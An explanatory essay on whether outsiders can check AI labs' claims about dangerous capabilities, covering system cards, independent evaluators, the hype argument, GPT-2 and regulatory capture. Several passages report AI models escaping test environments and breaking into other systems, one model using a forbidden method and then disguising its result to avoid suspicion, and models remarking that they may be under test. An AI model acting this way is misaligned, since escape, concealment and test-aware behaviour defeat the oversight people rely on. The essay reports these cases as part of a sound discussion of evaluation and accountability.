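# Can outsiders verify AI labs' claims about dangerous capabilities? Independent testing, hype and regulatory capture

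## What do AI labs claim about danger, and who checks?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models publish claims about the harm their models could do. Some are danger claims, such as that a model can break into well-defended computers or could help someone make a biological weapon. Others are safety claims, such as that a model falls below a danger threshold or poses little risk. Both usually appear in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with a new model. Some labs also publish periodic risk reports, in which they explain how much risk they think their models pose and give their evidence.

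AI labs run most of the tests behind their claims about dangerous capabilities themselves, often on models that nobody else can use yet. Critics suspect labs of exaggerating the danger to raise money or to get rules that suit them. Defenders answer that government and nonprofit testers have examined the models and confirmed the findings. These testers are third-party evaluators, a term that covers any organization other than the lab that tests its models or reviews its evidence. How far they can settle the dispute depends on what exactly the lab has claimed and how much of the evidence it lets them see.

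*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation running it. An outsider can therefore evaluate a model at length without verifying the lab's claim, if the claim was about something else. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through tools, prompts, computing power and repeated tries. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

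### Five kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that a model did something in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering problems (working out what a program does without its source code) when given four tries at each. Anyone with the model, the problems and a similar computing budget can rerun that test, but outsiders often lack one of the three. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found in their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods.

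Checking a claim of uplift requires comparing people who work with the model to a similar group who work without it. Test scores are a substitute for that comparison. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats, based partly on a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions. Astra scored about 56% on them, while human virologists averaged 22%. These scores measure the model's knowledge but don't show whether a novice would get further in the laboratory with its help. OpenAI concedes that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

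Labs also claim that attacks have taken place. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got out of their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The evidence for such break-ins is in logs, most of them held by the lab and some by the victim, so no benchmark can confirm what happened. The security researcher Thorsten Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), gave the labs credit for reporting the break-ins but wrote that nobody outside the labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

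The claim that AI is speeding up a lab's own research depends even more on private records. OpenAI's closest test of this claim uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. An outsider would need OpenAI's code to repeat the test. Even a perfect score would not show how much faster the lab as a whole now works. Measuring that would require data on staff time and computing budgets, and an estimate of what would have happened without the models.

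Last, a lab may claim that a model is below a danger threshold. This can be the hardest of the five claims to verify, because the test has to capture the dangerous skill, the testers have to draw out the model's best performance, and the threshold has to be in the right place. On one protein-prediction task, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored 0.40. But OpenAI also calls its test results a lower bound on what the model could do with more effort or better tools. A lower bound can show that a model is above a threshold, but showing that it is below one requires an upper bound.

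### The checkers

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, for unwanted behaviour and for weak safeguards. It publishes many of its results under its own name.

Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISI had roughly 30 staff in August 2026, about a third as many as AISI, according to the CNN reporter Hadas Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November it had no permanent leader and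 had stopped publishing its research.

METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews labs' risk reports. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, AISI and CAISI as outside evaluators of its models. SecureBio, a nonprofit, studies catastrophic biological risks and writes tests for them. Irregular, a company, tests models' ability to attack computer systems, and Apollo Research tests for deception and sabotage. Academics mostly work from published documents and public models.

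### One claim, from internal test to system card

OpenAI first reported Astra's cyber rating on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of internal tests on the unreleased model, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the top level in its own risk policy. It promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

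On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further, rating the model Critical and restating the definition of that level. A model qualifies if, with no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many strongly defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on strongly defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

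Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did well on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, though on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

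On 1 September, OpenAI's own statement was the only evidence readers had for this. The lab withheld the products' names because the flaws might still be unfixed, but it reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm them.

The system card followed on 3 September, the day of release, along with results from an outside tester, Irregular. It had run Astra on 226 challenges against real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and in Irregular's browser case, one of the browser's main defences was switched off.

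So an outsider confirmed a large jump in ability and real, previously unknown flaws, but not the part of the Critical definition about hardened systems. The public has only OpenAI's own experiments for that part, and OpenAI's judgement that the systems involved count as "many". Irregular's result does not refute the claim, because a gap in elicitation could explain the difference. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents for many hours.

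In the same card, OpenAI gives less evidence for its safety claim that Astra falls short of the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It supports this claim with its own tests. The card reports outside capability tests for cyber and biology, but none for self-improvement.

Outsiders can check a lab's claims at several stages. Irregular, SecureBio, AISI and Apollo all worked on Astra before release, when their findings could still have changed the launch. After release, anyone with an account can test the product, and on 28 September AISI published its own report on Astra's behaviour in simulated cyber tests. Outsiders need no permission to test models with downloadable weights. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which its developer had released openly. Others, like the Simula group, read what the lab has published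 and look for gaps. The least common approach is to test systems inside the company, as AISI has done by attacking frontier labs' internal monitoring systems to see whether they hold.

### What outsiders get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a lab can grant or refuse: access to the model, information about it, and time. The table runs from least access to most.

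| What the lab provides | What an outsider can do with it | What remains out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Test the product as customers get it | Abilities that refusals and filters block |
| A pre-release model | Find dangerous abilities before launch | The same, if the safeguards stay on |
| A model without safeguards | Measure what it could do for someone who got past them | Abilities that ordinary questioning fails to bring out |
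| The model's internals | Retrain it on chosen data, or read its internal activity | The lab's own test results, logs and decisions |
| Internal data and staff | Check claims about incidents, research speed and internal tests | Whatever the lab leaves out |

Researchers call the first three rows black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. With grey-box access, the tester can also examine some of the model's internals, and with white-box access, all of them.

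Test results depend heavily on safeguards. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks requiring proof-of-concept attacks, but it completed 92% with the looser settings that OpenAI reserves for vetted security workers. Someone who tested only the public product might conclude that OpenAI had made the danger up. Labs sometimes give testers models with the safeguards off. SecureBio had such a version of Astra, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards.

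Labs may give outside testers as little information as a yes or no. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which offers some reassurance but leaves METR relying on the lab's word. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. Labs have reasons to limit access, since a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways to bypass the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and legal agreements can probably contain most of that risk. They also point out that wider access guards against both overstating danger and missing it.

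Time is often the tightest limit on outside testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Apollo had three days with Astra and found little misbehaviour, but about half of the runs at the highest reasoning setting included a remark from the model that it might be under test. Such evaluation awareness may change how a model behaves. Apollo concluded that its low counts were not substantial evidence either way. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers also share a single connection with a cap on use, and run out of allowance before they can finish a large test.

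Outside testing depends largely on the lab's consent. AISI tested Astra before release, but Anthropic reportedly did not let it do the same with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### Is it true, why say it, and what follows?

Public argument about danger claims tends to confuse whether a claim is true with why the lab made it. Tests, logs and records can help show whether it is true. The hype argument, that labs overstate their models' power or danger because they gain from being thought powerful, is about motive, but people often use it to argue that the claim is false. A lab can also profit from a true statement. For example, Irregular's count of 86 solved challenges does not depend on why OpenAI announced its worries four weeks before launch.

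Whether a claim about danger justifies a proposed policy is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Worries about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry or some firms in it, are mostly about the policy. A model may be as dangerous as its maker says, and a licensing scheme the maker favours may still do more to keep out competitors than to reduce the danger.

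Labs also do not always welcome the policies that governments adopt. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. The Commerce Department later used export controls to force the company to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, over concerns that the safeguards could be bypassed. Gold reports that Anthropic called the action overblown and without basis in the technical facts. A person could believe the April warning and still agree with Anthropic about the ban.

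## Why do critics say the labs exaggerate the danger?

The best-known version of the hype argument appears in a passage by the writer Brian Phillips, which ayjay (2026) reposted in May. Phillips points out that carmakers do not launch a pickup truck by announcing how many people it might kill. He argues that a company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also calling it immensely powerful, and investors will pay far more for a stake in that than in a tool that makes life a little easier once someone fixes the bugs. He adds that investors can disregard the threat itself, since their losses won't matter if the world ends.

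People outside the labs can also spread the hype. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus puts much of the blame on independent campaigners who wanted to slow AI down. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) He argues that their claims that language models would soon change the world gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival.

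The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat people who promise salvation through AI and people who fear extinction from it as holding two versions of the same view, because both assume that the technology is enormously powerful and bound to arrive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that models keep improving but expect the effects to take decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. On their view, a lab could report its test results honestly and still be wrong about the danger.

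### Distraction and scarcity

Talk of future catastrophe can also draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this argument to the Associated Press in an analysis that the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). She said the companies are more comfortable discussing existential risk than data centres, mass surveillance or the use of AI in war, and pointed out that military AI systems are already used to kill people.

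Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, also distrusts the companies' warnings, though he doesn't think they overstate the danger. He thinks the catastrophic risks are real and that the labs' talk weakens the political will to do something about them.

Third, a warning might pay by making a product scarce. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, it gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. That is five times the price of its earlier Opus model, according to the Greek magazine LiFO's *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic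 τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;*. The magazine saw a clear financial benefit to Anthropic, but also thought that the price might be worth paying and that the warning might be right, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined.

Few executives at rival firms have made the accusation in public. The nearest example in the Associated Press analysis is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In a phone call on a conference stage, he agreed with President Trump that there had been too much alarmism about AI, but he did not say that the labs were alarmist on purpose. Nvidia would also lose business in a slowdown, because it sells the chips that labs train their models on.

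### What Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain in 2026

The experts, analysts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press for its analysis of 27 September 2026 thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more oversight of AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed within hours. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, while stock market investors were nervous and the US midterm elections were near.

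Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, described how this could bring in money. If the largest labs look like the safest bet, investors, chipmakers and cloud companies will favour them, and smaller competitors will struggle to raise funds or get computing power. Rolfes called the result a moat, with safety as the stated reason for it. Labs could gain this advantage without the favourable regulation that critics accuse them of using warnings to obtain.

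An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training its most advanced models, and that people want to know AI companies are developing the technology safely.

Anthropic's reply fairly answers the suggestion that it took up the cause for the sake of a stock market listing, but a company can hold a position for years and still exaggerate to support it. OpenAI points to what it did, which is harder to fake than a speech, although only OpenAI knows how much it gave up by pausing. The analysis shows that the companies had something to gain, but its evidence is the timing of the warnings and the judgement of people outside the two companies. It cites no internal document in which anyone decided to overstate a risk.

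### GPT-2

People on both sides of this argument keep citing GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had learned to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld it and published a much smaller version, fearing that people would use the large one to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse on social media.

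The GPT-2 announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. It does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which journalists now attach to the model. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issues.

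According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of deliberately creating hype around GPT-2 and making its work harder to replicate and verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a debate about publishing risky research. Ryan Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, explained why people were suspicious. News outlets give more coverage to dangerous AI, OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, and as a nonprofit it could expect publicity to bring in donations. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, believed its staff were sincere but conceded that outsiders had no way of knowing this.

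Outsiders were able to show that the model wasn't hard to copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a copy and planned to release it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy kept it private. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling then built a version of the full model and put it online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported scores similar to the original's on most of the datasets they tried.

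These copies confirmed that a model like GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI had reported, and showed that withholding it could delay others only briefly. They did not test whether people would use such a model to cause harm, as OpenAI had warned they might, so OpenAI and its partners looked for evidence of that while releasing larger versions in May and August.

Some of their findings supported the original worry. Researchers at Cornell showed people news articles written by GPT-2, some of them hand-picked, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

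When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI's accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), attributed much of the discussion of misuse to media attention. If so, publicity about the danger had prompted some of the interest in misusing the model.

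OpenAI published that finding on the day of the full release, so it covers only the smaller versions and other people's copies, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, the copies had been spreading for months by then. If access to a model of that size were enough to cause a flood of fake text, there should have been some sign of it.

Critics cite GPT-2 as a false alarm that made OpenAI famous. Defenders answer that OpenAI took a precaution with little downside under uncertainty and said so at the time. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, argued in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release was not much use because others could copy the model so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, has since grown warier of such predictions. In remarks that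 Simon Willison (2024) quoted, Clark called it a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

OpenAI's 2019 warning is weaker evidence about later danger claims than either side tends to assume. OpenAI feared what people might do with fluent text but could not point to any actual harm. Alberto Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, contrasts this with Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos, which listed things the model had already done, such as finding serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders can check for flaws in a browser, but in 2019 they could only wait to see whether people would use the model for propaganda.

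### Do the warnings follow the money?

If labs exaggerate for profit, they should stress danger mainly when it pays, and their claims should tend to fail when somebody checks them.

Warnings about jobs offer a test of the first prediction. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, a year later, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to list their shares, Amodei described automation as a way for workers to produce more, and Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about the loss of entry-level office work. In Hindustan Times' *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, the economist David Autor suggested that the executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected, or may have realised that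 it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy.

The second explanation fits the hype argument but also creates a problem for it. A few months later, with the listings still ahead, the same two executives were warning about catastrophe more loudly. A critic can reply that talk of mass unemployment frightens customers and voters while talk of superhuman power attracts investors, and this may be true. But if the same share sale can explain both softer and louder warnings, the hype argument will fit almost any warning unless its supporters say beforehand which dangers are good for business.

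A lab may also profit from keeping quiet about danger. In *Smokescreen*, Laura Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies to tobacco firms, which spent decades casting doubt on the harm their products did, and notes that AI companies have become more secretive about their research since 2020. Hiscott also mentions the cynical reading of their warnings, that industry leaders overstate risks to look like the only people who can manage them. Both distortions are plausible, and we can't tell from the profit motive alone which to expect in a given case.

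Restraint that costs money is evidence against the hype argument. Romero thought Anthropic must have had a good reason to withhold Mythos, because it was giving up so much revenue from consumers and businesses. The high price for partners reduces that loss, but selling to some 50 organisations is still a strange way to profit from a model that millions of people might have paid for. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, according to an Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Six weeks is a real sacrifice when competitors are close behind. An outsider would need the company's accounts and plans to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic, or whether some of it would have happened anyway.

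Labs have also published embarrassing information about themselves. Anthropic's system card for Mythos describes an earlier version that escaped its secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it escaped on public websites. In another case, the model used a forbidden method to get an answer, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. It is hard to see what a company gains by admitting that it failed to contain its own product, especially when it wants banks to buy that product. A determined critic could still call the escape a boast, since only a capable model could manage it. But a reputation for danger can lead to government action, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department made it withdraw the model.

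### Have the labs' predictions come true?

The second prediction, that claims will fail when checked, is easiest to test on dated forecasts, and critics have some good examples. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* marked the first anniversary of a forecast by Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, that AI employees with their own company accounts would be working in big firms within a year. It also recalled Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in six months. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed.

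Only two of those four forecasts came from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The others were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a much older prediction about radiologists by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The five forecasts are also a poor sample because they were chosen for being attention-grabbing.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) looked at a wider set, 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only by a little. Todd suggests that someone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

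The errors in the other direction were much larger. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by that September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

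Todd and the Ledger disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Ledger marks a prediction as missed if it has not come true by its deadline, whether it comes true a few months late or never. Amodei's forecast about code missed its deadline, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. This pattern of predicting things somewhat too early is what one would expect from people who have a mild incentive to exaggerate, or who work on a fast-moving technology and underestimate the practical obstacles, but not from labs that were inventing their models' abilities.

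However, Todd's scoring mainly covers what AI can do, and claims of danger are also about the consequences. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result. Growth, employment and daily life have changed far less than many of those people expected. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and economic output have yet to appear, though most forecasters, Todd included, had not expected them by now. On a smaller scale, GPT-2 wrote as well as OpenAI had said, but the feared wave of misuse did not come. The labs' record is a reason to believe them when they say a model can do something difficult, but a much weaker reason to believe their predictions of how much harm will follow.

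## Do labs use warnings to shape regulation in their own favour?

A warning can attract investors without government action, but a lab profits from regulation only if officials adopt a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the lab. Economists and political scientists have studied this tactic for more than 50 years, mostly in older industries such as trucking, airlines and banking.

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices or measures against substitute products, but Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control who can enter its market. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let in any new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

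Stigler also studied American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Across the 48 states he compared, limits were looser where railway journeys were long, because trucks competed poorly over long distances. They were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. So both the railways' interests and the damage that heavy trucks do to bad roads seem to have mattered.

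In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, described how such rules win public support. While reviewing regulations for the government, he had been surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. In AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be labs that gain from the resulting rules. A lab might both fear a catastrophe and gain from the rules, and the fear might be justified.

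Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people are too quick to see capture, because almost any rule benefits someone. They define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest is, specifically enough for others to dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. Showing that a company had a motive or benefited isn't enough.

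### How a danger claim could pay

Suppose a lab announces that its new model can break into well-defended computers. Alarmed legislators propose compulsory tests and audits. They need advice on what to require, and the lab knows more about testing such models than they do. The lab recommends roughly what it already does, so it has little to change when the law takes effect, while its competitors have to catch up.

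The cost of complying can then favour large companies. If an audit programme costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 40% for a company with $50 million. Useful rules can have this effect too. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: established firms can afford drug approval more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

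A law can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal regulation, published alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would do so. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup with little revenue would usually be exempt, however large its model. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

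Licensing could also help incumbents if companies need approval before releasing a model. An established lab can live on sales of its existing products while it waits, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. Approval may also protect a lab in court if the law treats approval as a substitute for product liability. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that liability grows with the harm a product does, whereas an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb.

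A lab's experts can influence the regulator without anyone acting in bad faith. Officials who rely on people from the industry may gradually adopt its assumptions. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, but they still require evidence that firms intended this result and that it harmed the public.

### What people in AI policy say

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of capture in AI policy, and it finds more concern about weak rules than about strict ones. It draws on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in January and February 2024. The team spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and ten people or groups from think tanks, advocacy organisations and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose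 AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Form of influence | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power | 10 |
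| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical and social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

Warning of a danger can be a form of agenda-setting, because it suggests which harms officials should worry about. But in many of the examples interviewees gave, companies played danger down. They told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that the engineers who really understood AI were not afraid of it.

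Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that labs were not trying to protect a market because their products were not yet a commercial success. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

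The study is a useful record of what informed people thought, but it didn't measure how much any company had changed a law. It is also nearly three years old. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn billions of dollars from their models, so the argument that they have no market to protect no longer holds. The argument about training costs still holds, at least for companies that want to compete at the frontier.

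### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He mainly blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

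Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account of Sacks, quotes him on a podcast in May 2025 calling loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries. He complained that Anthropic chose the most sensational version of each worry, without evidence for it, and that it had an agenda.

Jack Clark of Anthropic called the October attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

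In May 2025, Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). It later backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require labs to disclose more about their safety work. This supports Sacks's claim that Anthropic wanted state regulation, but not his claim about why. The lobbying also angered White House officials, which fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic was trying to win over its regulator.

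The argument changed in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for labs to slow down. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's, that labs in democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements abroad. Anthropic would adopt the first step at once, but Amodei wanted government support for the second because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. He acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

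Sacks, who by then had left the czar post and chaired a council of presidential advisers, told the labs to go ahead and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that they did not need a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that overrode product liability, or evaluators to police weaker competitors. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named. If the labs demanded their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down, he wrote, that would show they were after regulatory capture.

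This is a fairer test than asking whether Amodei is sincere, because it separates what a lab will give up from what it wants in return. Anthropic has passed part of it by bringing in embedded evaluators and delaying its next model before any law required either. But a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, and two leading labs that agree to slow down together risk breaking the antitrust law that Sacks wants to keep in force. Even the Townhall column, which takes Sacks's side, accepts that such talks would otherwise be an antitrust problem. We would therefore expect companies to ask for government help with coordination whether they wanted to form a cartel or were honestly worried.

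In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, summarised the plan as letting the government block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too, according to the Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted. The rules might well burden Anthropic's competitors, but a power to stop training would seriously threaten the company furthest ahead.

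Sacks would leave more to the market and the courts, but others who distrust Amodei want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is real. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, may also have a financial interest, because light regulation may help the startups that venture capitalists invest in. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation serves their own interests. This doesn't make Sacks wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of a financial interest should discount Sacks's reply for the same reason.

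### The fight over open-weight models

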